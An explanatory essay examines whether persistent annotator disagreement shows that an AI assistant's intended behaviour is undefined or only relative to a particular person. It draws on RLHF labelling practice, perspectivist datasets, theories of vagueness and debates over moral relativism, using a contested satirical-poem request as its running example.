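# Does annotator disagreement show that intended AI behaviour is undefined, or only that it is relative to a person?

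## The question that disagreement about an AI system's behaviour raises

Annotator disagreement occurs when people who judge the same item, such as a sentence, a photograph or a chatbot's reply, give different answers. Developers of AI systems encounter it constantly because they use the judgements of these people, called annotators or raters, both to teach a system how to behave and to check whether it does. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or badly worded instructions, and better instructions reduce it. Some remains even when the annotators are attentive and know the subject, and an input on which this happens is a contested input. If informed people still disagree about what an assistant should do with a request, is there anything the assistant should have done?

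When annotators disagree about an input, it may mean that no behaviour counts as the intended one on that input. It may also mean that each person has a definite answer, so "intended" is incomplete until somebody says whose intention counts. These two readings are compatible as they stand, and most of the argument is about what must be added before they conflict.

### Where the labels come from

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a model with only this training tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore train it further using human judgements, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),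 nobody can write down a formula that scores replies the way people would, so developers use people's preferences as a proxy.

Coyne breaks the procedure into four steps. Annotators rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Where more than one annotator ranked the same output, the developers aggregate the rankings. They use the result to build a reward model, a second system that can score any possible output. Then they adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers, and notes that production teams repeat the cycle with fresh data.

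In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators labelled a "gold" set of preferences under a strict protocol, and language models then produced further "silver" labels conditioned on the human ones. A single human decision about a doubtful case could therefore influence the machine-made labels too.

Testing works in a similar way. A test set pairs each item with a label, which is somebody's judgement of that item. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark whose labels came from a language model, had ten annotators check each sampled item against a stated safety rule. A sampled response took the label that more than half of the annotators chose, and a 5–5 split counted as a tie. The majority label matched the benchmark's own on 82.7% of the sampled responses, counting ties as non-matches.

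The gold label is the single label recorded as the correct answer for an example. Aroyo and Welty (2015) write in *Truth Is a Lie* that a gold standard specifies the right output for each example, so that developers can train on some examples and measure performance on others. Often the label isn't decided by a vote, because they report that, to limit cost, a single person commonly labels the vast majority of examples, often more than 90 percent, and annotators overlap only on a small remainder used to measure agreement.

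### Why the majority decides

When several people label an item, majority vote is the usual way to choose one answer. It is simple, and it can be more accurate than a single annotator. If an item has a correct answer and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three annotators and about 94% with five. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of annotators. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) considers yes/no tasks where annotators are equally reliable and the two answers are about equally common. It finds that majority vote matches the best possible rule based on the annotators' error rates, over a wide range of those rates.

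There is also a political case for majority rule. Coyne observes that it is the default way to settle disagreements, and that many people think it gives even the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some.

These justifications don't support the same conclusion. The arithmetic works only if there is a correct answer. The political case doesn't require one, but it justifies only a decision, which is no evidence that an answer existed before the vote. The difference hardly matters for "Does this image contain a bird?" In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) thinks a single gold label makes sense for that question, because people agree on the answer, but often doesn't for "Is this comment toxic?"

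On questions of that kind, the gold label also discards information about disagreement that people may want later. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers judge each for sexism. Under the standard practice, they note, a comment that two of three annotators call sexist gets the same label as one that all three call sexist, and a model that agrees with the third annotator counts as wrong. Similarly, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), RLHF developers train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or downweight items with high disagreement, and the resulting score does not show whether people disagreed.

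### From noise to variation

For a long time, researchers treated annotator disagreement as noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces one influential line of work back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed a way to estimate each item's hidden true label together with each annotator's error rates.

Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption with examples from medical text. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents showed signs of a particular disease. When asked how the sentence related the drug to the disease, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Most experts could not tell the two apart in the sentence either, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that no single interpretation was the true one. They found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement but did not improve quality,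 because the guidelines pushed annotators into choices they might not have thought valid. They called disagreement "not noise but signal", and proposed recording how many people chose each option and using the spread as information about the sentence.

Plank later grouped several strands of this work under the name "human label variation", which she distinguishes from errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further, treating variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) and arguing that developers should preserve it in the preference data they use to align language models.

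This history changed what careful researchers keep in their datasets. It is less helpful for the question about intended behaviour, because much of it concerns description. A system that describes a comment can correctly report that 60% of people would call it toxic, but an assistant that receives a request has to choose how to respond.

### A satirical poem

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a satirical poem about the founder of a religion. Of ten annotators, four say the assistant should write the poem, three say it should write a milder version, and three say it should decline. All ten are careful and know something about satire and the religion. They hear one another's reasons, and a month later each gives the same answer.

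For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to prompts on which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI lists disagreement within the crowd as one of the study's limitations, including cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone".

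The conflicts can be specific. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same study that includes participants' criteria for a good response. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. Both received a positive average rating, but no reply can satisfy both.

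### The two readings, stated exactly

For a request *x* and a person *i*, let A(*i*,*x*) be the set of responses that *i* accepts as what the system should do. It is a set because a person might accept more than one response. It must reflect the person's considered judgement, which may differ from the label recorded on a form. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) has a close equivalent, the "stable response set", which contains the options that a rater would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully.

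**Annotator-relative determinacy** is the claim that A(*i*,*x*) has exactly one member for every *i*.

**Population-level indeterminacy** is the claim that there is no intended response on *x* when nobody has named a person whose intention is meant. If I(*x*) denotes the intended response without reference to any person, the claim is that I(*x*) has no value.

Of the ten annotators, Amira accepts only the poem, Ben only a refusal, and Chloe only the milder version. Each accepts exactly one response, and if the other seven do too, annotator-relative determinacy holds. Yet no response is acceptable to all three, so the group shares no answer and I(*x*) may well have no value. Annotator-relative determinacy can therefore hold for a request even when I(*x*) is undefined.

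The apparent conflict comes from wrongly inferring "there is one answer for all people" from "for each person there is one answer". Everyone in a room has exactly one date of birth, but they need not all have the same one, so anyone who asks "What is the date of birth?" has to say whose.

The lack of a shared answer doesn't establish population-level indeterminacy either. Whether I(*x*) is indeterminate depends on what gives it a value. If only unanimous acceptance can, I(*x*) has no value here. If a majority of more than half can, the 4–3–3 split yields no label, but the same people would have produced a 7–3 majority for "comply" if the form had offered only "comply" and "decline" and Chloe's camp had ticked "comply". If there is one right answer that some of the ten have missed, I(*x*) has a value whatever the count.

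The annotators' disagreement doesn't show whether intended behaviour is undefined or relative to a person, because someone who held either view would have predicted the same ten labels. The labels don't even show that each annotator has just one answer, since a person torn between two options still has to tick one. The dispute is over whether the question has an answer when it names no person, and whether anyone needs to ask it in that form.

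### Principals and indices

A system's principal is the person or body whose intentions or judgements it should follow. An index is a stated reference to a principal, which turns "the intended behaviour" into "the behaviour that this principal intends". With an index, the poem becomes a more ordinary problem. The assistant should decline if Ben is the principal and write the poem if Amira is.

Companies specify what intended behaviour is relative to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. The models should follow it even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case.

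Annotation tasks often don't specify whose standard applies. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator might play. As an extension of the designers, Ben answers as he thinks they would, and they may overrule him when he guesses wrong. As a source of evidence, he reports on some fact, or on what his community finds acceptable. As an authority, he helps decide the matter because he belongs to a representative sample of the public. His label is "decline" in every case, but it refers to a different principal, or to none. The wording of the task sometimes reveals which role the designers had in mind. "Which best fits company policy?" points to the designers, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" points to the community. An instruction simply to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits all three roles. Outsiders can seldom determine whose standard was meant from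 published information, because developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

Someone who holds the annotator-relative view can say that the question of what behaviour is intended only needs to specify whose instructions count, and that every real deployment has such a person. But developers often train, test and criticise a system as though they had specified this person when they haven't. Specifying the developer doesn't always help either, because the developer's own staff may disagree about the poem much as the ten annotators did.

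### What counts as a mistake

A system can be wrong on an input only if something determines what it should have done there. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that one benefit of a published specification is that it "lets us identify whether a model response is intended". Without some standard of this kind, someone who complains that the assistant wrongly refused the poem is saying only that they would have preferred a different response.

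The same replies can receive different test scores depending on how contested requests are treated. Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests, 100 of them contested, and the system does what everyone wants on 855 of the other 900. If the contested requests have no intended behaviour, they are excluded and the system scores 95%. If majority labels are the standard and the system matches 50 of the 100, it scores 90.5%. If the developer's policy is the standard and the system matches it on 80, it scores 93.5%. If the standard is what a particular principal wants, and that principal would have declined most of the contested requests, the system matches on 20 and scores 87.5%.

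How an evaluation treats disagreement can change which model it selects. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as replacements for human raters of toxicity in online comments. The usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected when they allowed for items with more than one correct rating.

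## The view that intended behaviour is undefined where people disagree

One explanation of the split over the satirical poem is that there is no response the assistant was supposed to give. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Only people's intentions and judgements determine which response is the intended one.
2. Competent, informed people remain divided over this request.
3. Nothing else breaks the tie.

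If all three are true, nothing makes any response the intended one, so I(*x*), the intended response when nobody has specified a person, is undefined.

Disagreement alone would not show that intended behaviour is undefined. Jurors can disagree about whether the defendant was at the scene, even though there is a fact about whether he was. The first premise is supposed to rule out a comparable fact about the poem.

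### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible because intentions belong to people. The load that engineers intended a bridge to carry depends on what they had in mind. But intentions can be general. Engineers who want the bridge to carry "whatever the law requires" intend a particular figure, even if none of them has looked it up. In the same way, a developer might intend the assistant to do whatever is morally right. If there is a moral fact about the poem, the response that developer intends is one that all ten annotators could have missed. So the first premise rules out a hidden right answer only if the developer has no such intention or there is no such fact.

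The second premise is partly empirical, and researchers first had to show that the disagreements were not just due to carelessness. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) did this for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 crowdworkers to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable items, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

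They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise around a true answer, the ratings for a pair would form a single bell curve centred on that answer. For each pair they set ten ratings aside, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could have several peaks, and checked which better predicted the ten. For most pairs the two models did equally well, so one peak was enough. Where one model did better, it was nearly always the one with several peaks, which means the ten ratings split in much the same way as the rest.

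By 2019, there was good evidence that collecting more ratings doesn't always resolve a disagreement. This evidence doesn't establish the second premise, however. The raters were crowdworkers with deliberately brief instructions, and they were judging what follows from a sentence, not what an assistant should do. A disagreement that recurs with new raters can also disappear once the raters learn more and talk to one another.

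Philosophers have looked for moral disagreements that would survive such improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. One candidate is the disagreement between Northerners and Southerners in the United States over the South's "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. John Doris and others argue that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this disagreement. Critics answer that these people may not have reflected systematically on their moral beliefs, and that this is also a shortcoming. According to the entry, it may be too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement is radical without a clear list of what counts as a shortcoming.

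Developers have the same difficulty with annotators. If Ben declines the poem partly because it would hurt believers, his feeling could be distorting his judgement or informing it, and a developer who calls all ten annotators competent has already taken a position on which it is.

The third premise fails whenever somebody has adopted a tie-breaker in advance. If the developer had decided that the assistant should follow the largest group, the intended response would be the poem, which got four votes. Without such a decision, the tie-breaker could also be caution, which favours declining, or compromise, which favours the milder version. Choosing among these rules after seeing the labels is too late to settle what was intended. The argument therefore applies only where the developer's policy does not cover the case, is too vague, or was written by people who disagree about what it requires.

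### Four meanings of "undefined"

Even if the premises hold for the poem, "the intended response is undefined" could mean four different things, each with different consequences for an assistant that declines.

| What "undefined" means | What follows for the poem | Was declining a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| No response is right | The poem, the milder version and the refusal are all wrong | Yes, and so was every alternative |
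| Several responses are acceptable | The assistant may give any of the three | No |
| It is unsettled which response is right | Nothing determines whether the assistant should write or decline | This is unsettled too |
| A right response exists but nobody can know it | One of the three is correct | Possibly, but nobody can find out |

The argument doesn't support the claim that every response is wrong, just as the lack of a speed limit doesn't make every speed illegal. It also doesn't support the claim that a right response exists but is unknowable. If judgements alone determine the answer, and all the judgements are available, no relevant fact remains unknown.

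The claim that several responses are acceptable depends on the further assumption that any response with a competent supporter is good enough. Amira, Ben and Chloe each accept only one response, so none of them thinks the assistant may choose. Without that assumption, the argument best supports the claim that the right response is unsettled.

### Labels that nobody can know

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by an indeterminate label. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studies patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest, many of them still in a coma. A model that predicts recovery could help doctors decide whether to continue life support. But when they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered. Of the 2,676 patients in the study, all from one American medical centre, 1,650 had no knowable label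 for this reason.

An international panel of 38 experts reviewed cases of this kind. They could ask questions about each patient's record, then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered if life support had continued. In many cases, at least one expert thought the patient had substantial potential to recover.

Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed in how they handled the missing outcomes. One ignored these patients. Another assumed the doctors had been right and none of the patients would have recovered. A third copied the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome was known. Others used the experts' estimates, for example by taking the average or the most optimistic of three.

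The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes. Their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients who recovered above those who didn't, ranged from 0.921 to 0.927, where 1 is perfect. Their predictions diverged widely for the other patients. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support. Under the model built on the assumption that the doctors had been right, 52.0% of these patients would have met this threshold, compared with 0.6% under the model based on the most optimistic expert. For 323 patients, or 19.6%, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%.

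Schoeffer and colleagues call labels indeterminate when at least some of the true labels are "unknowable" and every way of estimating them involves unverifiable assumptions or arbitrary choices. They add that at most one of the candidate labels can be correct. Their definition therefore concerns what people can know. Three experts might give a patient a 0%, 10% and 50% chance of recovery, but whether she would have woken up doesn't depend on their opinions, so their disagreement doesn't make it undefined.

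The study therefore doesn't give good support to the claim that the poem has no intended response, but its lesson about testing does apply to AI assistants. A developer could train one assistant on majority labels and another on the most cautious label for each request. The two might behave alike on every uncontested request but differently on most contested ones, so a test of only uncontested requests wouldn't reveal the difference.

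### Ambiguous and vague instructions

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, use "indeterminacy" to mean that an item has more than one correct response. They trace this to ambiguous task instructions, which give too little information to identify a unique interpretation, and vague ones, which don't indicate where to draw the line.

In their example of ambiguity, raters must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater might know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. If the instructions stated where William lived and who was speaking, much of the disagreement would probably disappear. Vagueness is harder to remove, because two raters may know exactly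 what a joke means and who told it and still disagree about whether it is harsh enough to count as derogatory.

The boundary between vagueness and ambiguity is less sharp than it may seem. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which a word's possible meanings are close together. For example, "tall" could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

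Both faults could affect the poem. "Satirical" might mean teasing or scornful, and even someone who knows it means scornful may not know how much scorn is too much.

Guerdan and colleagues count a model's response as correct if it is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. In their simulation with synthetic data, scoring against a single gold label underestimated performance, and the error grew with the share of indeterminate items. In the earlier test of 1,000 requests, the system does what everyone wants on 855 of the 900 uncontested ones. If each of its responses to the 100 contested requests is correct on some reasonable interpretation, it scores 95.5%, higher than under any of the standards applied before. The method suits tasks in which several responses are acceptable. It is too generous if annotators disagree because some of them consider the others'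 preferred response a serious failure.

### Making a vague term precise

Supervaluationism is among the most popular theories of vagueness, according to Mahtani (2018) in *Vagueness*. It starts from the fact that people could make a vague word precise in several ways without misusing it. "Tall" could mean over 178 cm or over 185 cm, but it couldn't mean over 90 cm. Each admissible way of making the word precise is called a precisification, or sharpening. A claim is true if it holds on every sharpening, false if it fails on every one, and neither true nor false if it holds on some and fails on others. So it is true that a man of 210 cm is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 180 cm is.

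In the poem example, suppose that each annotator's considered answer is an admissible sharpening of "the intended response". "The intended response is the poem" is true on Amira's sharpening but false on Ben's and Chloe's, so overall it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the milder version and for declining. But if all ten annotators would reject a poem that accuses the founder of made-up crimes, it is true that the assistant shouldn't write one.

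Giving each of the three claims a third value, "indefinite", and calculating the values of compound claims from their parts gives the wrong results. "The intended response is the poem and the intended response is a refusal" is false, because the assistant can't do both. "The intended response is the poem and the intended response is the poem" is indefinite, because it just repeats an indefinite claim. But both compounds have two indefinite halves, so the calculation must give them the same value. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* calls logical links between borderline claims "penumbral connections", and rejects three-valued truth tables because they can't accommodate them. Supervaluationism can, because no sharpening makes both the poem and the refusal the intended response.

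Each of the ten annotators accepts exactly one response, so on every sharpening "exactly one response is the intended one" is true and "there is no intended response" is false. A supervaluationist should therefore accept the first claim, reject the second, and conclude only that no particular response is determinately the intended one. Some people find it hard to believe that there is an intended response if no particular response is determinately the intended one.

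The theory also doesn't identify which sharpenings are admissible, though it explains what follows once they are known. The number of people behind each sharpening makes no difference, so if 99 careful annotators would write the poem and one would decline, the answer is as unsettled as it would be if they split 50 to 50. To avoid this, a developer would have to show that the dissenter's answer is inadmissible for some reason other than that the dissenter is outnumbered.

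Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes two standards for a valid argument. On the global standard, if the premises are true on all sharpenings, the conclusion must be too. On the local standard, the conclusion must be true on each sharpening that makes the premises true. The step from "the assistant should decline" to "the assistant should decline on every admissible sharpening" meets the global standard but not the local one, because on Ben's sharpening the premise is true and the conclusion is false. A developer who records Ben's label as the gold label takes much the same step, which is safe only if every other admissible answer is also to decline.

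### Indeterminacy in ethics

Moral philosophers have also used indeterminacy to explain persistent disagreement, though usually to defend the existence of moral truths. If such truths exist and fully informed, rational people still disagree, then someone must be wrong even though nobody has made an identifiable mistake. One reply is that some moral questions may have no determinate answer, either because moral terms are vague or because the values involved are incommensurable, so people who disagree about them needn't have overlooked anything. Russ Shafer-Landau examined this reply in 1994, and Vasile (2010) develops it at length in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*.

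The main difficulty is that ideal judges ought to notice the indeterminacy. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* gives the example of Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in playing with string. Two people might differ at first about whether Cornelius is a kitten, but they would soon agree that he is a borderline case. If a moral question is indeterminate, we might expect well-informed people to agree about that too.

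Constructivists, who think that moral truths depend on the verdicts of idealised judges, can reply that a question is indeterminate because the judges fail to converge, so the judges couldn't have detected the indeterminacy before giving their verdicts. Realists can't say this, because they think that the moral facts are there already. Shafer-Landau suggests that realists instead accept that ideal judges would all agree that the question is indeterminate. The judges would then fail to converge on one answer without disagreeing.

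Vasile illustrates the difference with two people who face the same hard choice. If one does A and the other does B, and neither thinks the other unreasonable, they have merely failed to converge. If each also insists that choosing differently would be unreasonable for anyone, they disagree, and Vasile thinks at least one of them has made a mistake. Amira could likewise mean that she would have the assistant write the poem but can see why others wouldn't. She rejects Ben's answer only if she means that any assistant that declines has failed.

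A defender of the argument about intended behaviour can give the constructivists' answer, because the argument's first premise is already constructivist. But that answer helps only until the annotators learn that they disagree, and these ten know it and haven't changed their answers. If they believed that only people's judgements determine the intended response, they should have concluded that there isn't one. Perhaps the form gave them no way to say so. Otherwise, either they think there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote, or they are reporting what they themselves want from the assistant. Neither explanation fits well with the view that the intended response is undefined.

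Another objection is that the moral questions that look vague are often not the ones competent people dispute most fiercely. This objection may be weaker for contested requests, since the disagreements in OpenAI's study clustered around the limits of acceptable speech, where vague boundaries are common. Still, people usually lack confidence in either answer to a borderline case, so if Amira and Ben are both certain, vagueness is a poor explanation of why they differ.

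Dougherty reports another problem for philosophers who think the indeterminacy is in language. Suppose someone is agonising over an act that seems borderline wrong, and an anthropologist tells her that, by her community's conventions, the word "wrong" does apply to it. It would be strange if that settled what she should do. Learning more about how English speakers use "intended" wouldn't help a developer decide about the poem either. Everyone understands the word, but they don't know whose intention the developer is asking about.

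### Whose intention?

The chief objection to the argument is that it starts from particular people's intentions but draws a conclusion about "the intended response" without specifying whose intention that is. Amira can intend the poem and Ben a refusal without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar move in ethics. Some societies judge polygamy acceptable and others don't, but these judgements don't conflict if each implicitly refers to the society that makes it. On this view, the request for the poem has an intended response relative to each person, but no single one for everyone.

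The best reply is that an assistant can't act on ten intentions at once. It will write the poem, write a milder version or decline, and its developer's policy will determine which. Personalisation is also a policy. If the assistant writes the poem for Amira and declines for Ben, the developer has decided that each user's own standard should govern, and a believer who comes across Amira's poem online may object to that decision. Because one system must act under one policy towards everyone, its developer has to ask what it should do, not only what it should do by each person's standard. If nothing settles that question, the intended behaviour is undefined, even if we can list what each person wants.

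People can face this predicament without AI. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines that you said something at a party that might count as a promise to vote for Mary, but you now prefer Fred's policies. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk. This makes it a borderline case of promising, so no further fact would settle whether you promised, and you still have to vote. Williams calls the problem of giving moral guidance in such cases the Decision Ought Challenge.

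Williams also points out that indeterminacy about a morally relevant fact needn't make it indeterminate what you should do. A moral code might include the rule that a borderline promise never outweighs other considerations. You could then vote for Fred, even though it was still unsettled whether you had promised. A developer can likewise adopt the rule that when careful annotators are divided, the assistant offers the milder version. The assistant then has a definite instruction, even if the annotators' answers didn't determine a single intended response.

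The reply therefore establishes that somebody must decide, and that once the developer has decided, there is an intended response relative to the developer. It also changes the question from what people intend to what the system should do, which is the question a developer can't avoid. The first premise was plausible because it was about what people intend. It is much less obvious that only people's intentions and judgements settle what the system should do, and someone who thinks there is a right answer about the poem will deny that they do.

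The argument is stronger when the intentions that count are specified as those of a group. Suppose the developer's policy is that the assistant should do what its ten-person policy team intends. The team splits four, three and three over the poem, and nobody has said how to resolve a split. The intended behaviour is then undefined even though the policy specifies whose intentions count.

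## The view that intended behaviour is defined for each person

A ten-member policy team that disagrees about the satirical poem has no shared intention, but each member may know exactly what the assistant should do. On the annotator-relative view, these individual intentions are all there is to know about the intended response until somebody says whose intention counts.

Suppose Amira and Ben face each other across a table with a lamp at one end. Amira says the lamp is on the left and Ben says it is on the right. Neither has misjudged where it is, and a vote wouldn't settle the question, because "the lamp is on the left" is incomplete without specifying whose left. People who hold the relative view think that "the intended response is the poem" is incomplete in the same way. On their view, Ben answers "decline" because he is applying his own standard, not because he tried and failed to give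 Amira's answer.

The relative view replaces I(*x*), the intended response to request *x*, with I(*i*,*x*), the one response that person *i* accepts. I(Amira, poem) is the poem, and I(Ben, poem) is a refusal. People who hold this view think I(*x*) is missing an argument, the person, whereas people who think intended behaviour is undefined think I(*x*) has no value for this request.

Defining the answer relative to a person doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Ben can see that the lamp is on Amira's left, and he can know that she would want the poem. A developer who assumes that she would be happy with the milder version is wrong about her.

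### Perspectivism

Among researchers who build datasets, the closest position to this view is perspectivism, which treats variation among annotators' labels as information. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) contrast it with the older practice of treating annotators as "noisy approximators" of a single true label. They think the older practice conflates two senses of "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but she is not necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community that a comment is about and understand it better than the other annotators, in which case the average may be the prejudiced label.

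Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people but may still reduce them to one, usually by a form of majority vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train and test a model. Later definitions of the weak form are slightly stricter. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) define even weak perspectivism as preserving the individual labels. A weak perspectivist might therefore publish all ten answers about the poem but train the assistant to write it, because the largest group gave that answer, while a strong perspectivist would train and test the assistant on all ten.

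One argument for keeping each annotator's labels is that the majority's answers may not match those of any one person. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. This is a good reason to doubt that the majority's answers represent the group, but it doesn't support the relative view, since 13 doctors can each make different mistakes about images that have a right answer.

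The easiest way to train on every label is to include one copy of an item for each label it received. The poem request would appear ten times, four of them with the label "write the poem". A model trained on those copies can learn that 40% of annotators would write it, but it can't learn what Ben wants, because the copies don't record who gave which label. The relative view requires that record, and some researchers keep it and fit models to particular annotators. Fleisig and colleagues report that this has improved performance on tasks such as question answering.

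Perspectivists needn't believe that intended behaviour is relative to a person. Fleisig and colleagues write that when reasonable people fully understand a task and still differ, this can leave the ground truth "undefined", which is closer to the view that intended behaviour is undefined. A researcher who thinks the poem has no intended response has just as much reason to keep all ten labels as one who thinks the intended response differs by person. Fleisig and colleagues also say that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels, because a model typically gives one output and researchers lack other ways to score it.

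It also matters whether intended behaviour is defined for each person or for each group. Developers might prefer groups because asking every user is expensive. But in one study of hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues review, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken separately, did little to predict who would disagree. In another, knowing whether annotators thought toxic content online was a problem helped a great deal. A developer who knows only Ben's age and sex may give him a standard that other men his age hold but he does not.

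The relative view also poorly explains disagreements that come from missing information. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, separate ambiguous inputs, which people interpret differently because they lack context, from polyphonic ones, on which several perspectives are valid. An apparent threat to "take this bitch out" is ambiguous if the speaker might be talking about a dog. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Only the second kind of disagreement calls for defining intended behaviour for each person. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers had paid little attention to the difference, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in published datasets is polyphonic.

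### What "inappropriate" means

Suppose the annotators use a form to mark whether the request for the poem is inappropriate. Ben ticks "yes" and Amira ticks "no". The relative view implies that both may be right, and philosophers have worked out two ways this could be true.

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel 2003) gives the standard definition. A disagreement is faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them enough.

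He then gives a short proof that this can't happen. If the request is inappropriate, Amira believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ben does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Realists accept the conclusion. Contextualists and relativists each reject a different part of the argument.

According to **contextualism**, which Kölbel calls indexical relativism, Amira and Ben never disagreed, because they answered different questions. "Inappropriate" means something like "inappropriate by my standards", so Ben said the request violates his standards and Amira said it doesn't violate hers. *Binding, Genericity, and Predicates of Personal Taste* defends a view of this kind about "fun" and "tasty", arguing that they depend on context as "local" does. A bar that is local for Amira may not be local for Ben.

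Contextualists have to choose whose standards "inappropriate" refers to. Kölbel lists several options for judgements of taste, including the speaker's own preferences and the standard of the speaker's group. If "inappropriate" means "inappropriate by the standards of my community", and Amira and Ben belong to the same community, one of them is wrong after all.

According to **relativism**, they answered the same question, but the truth of an answer depends on a standard. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, compares this with the way truth depends on time. "It is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without changing its meaning. In the same way, "roller coasters are fun" can be true relative to one person and false relative to another, even though the second denies exactly what the first asserts. A relativist can then block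 Kölbel's proof by saying that Ben makes a mistake only if he believes something untrue by his own standards.

In John MacFarlane's version, by contrast, the relevant standards belong to the person who assesses a statement, who may not be the person who made it (Sodoma, 2021, *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*).

| Account | Do Amira and Ben contradict each other? | Whose standards decide whether Ben's answer is true? |
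|---|---|---|
| Contextualism (speaker's standards) | No | Ben's, because his answer is about them |
| Relativism (speaker's standards) | Yes | Ben's |
| Relativism (assessor's standards) | Yes | Those of whoever is judging his answer |

If contextualism is right, a majority vote among ten annotators adds up answers to ten different questions. It is like asking ten people "Do you have a headache?" If six say yes, headaches are common in the group, but the other four aren't wrong, because each person answered about their own head. If relativism is right, the annotators all answer the same question, but the vote still combines answers that are true by different standards. A developer can therefore record whose standard each label reflects without first deciding between the two theories. On MacFarlane's version of relativism, a developer who judges Ben's label by the company's standards can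 call it false, even if Ben applied his own standards perfectly.

However, these theories can't show that the relative view is correct. Sodoma points out that neither contextualism about moral language nor moral relativism entails the other. Evidence about how people use "inappropriate" doesn't settle whether what the assistant should do depends on a person's standards.

### Alignment with a principal

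More direct support comes from the way some researchers define alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He separates this from the problem of working out which action is right. Under this definition, the question of whether an assistant is aligned is incomplete unless it specifies a particular person.

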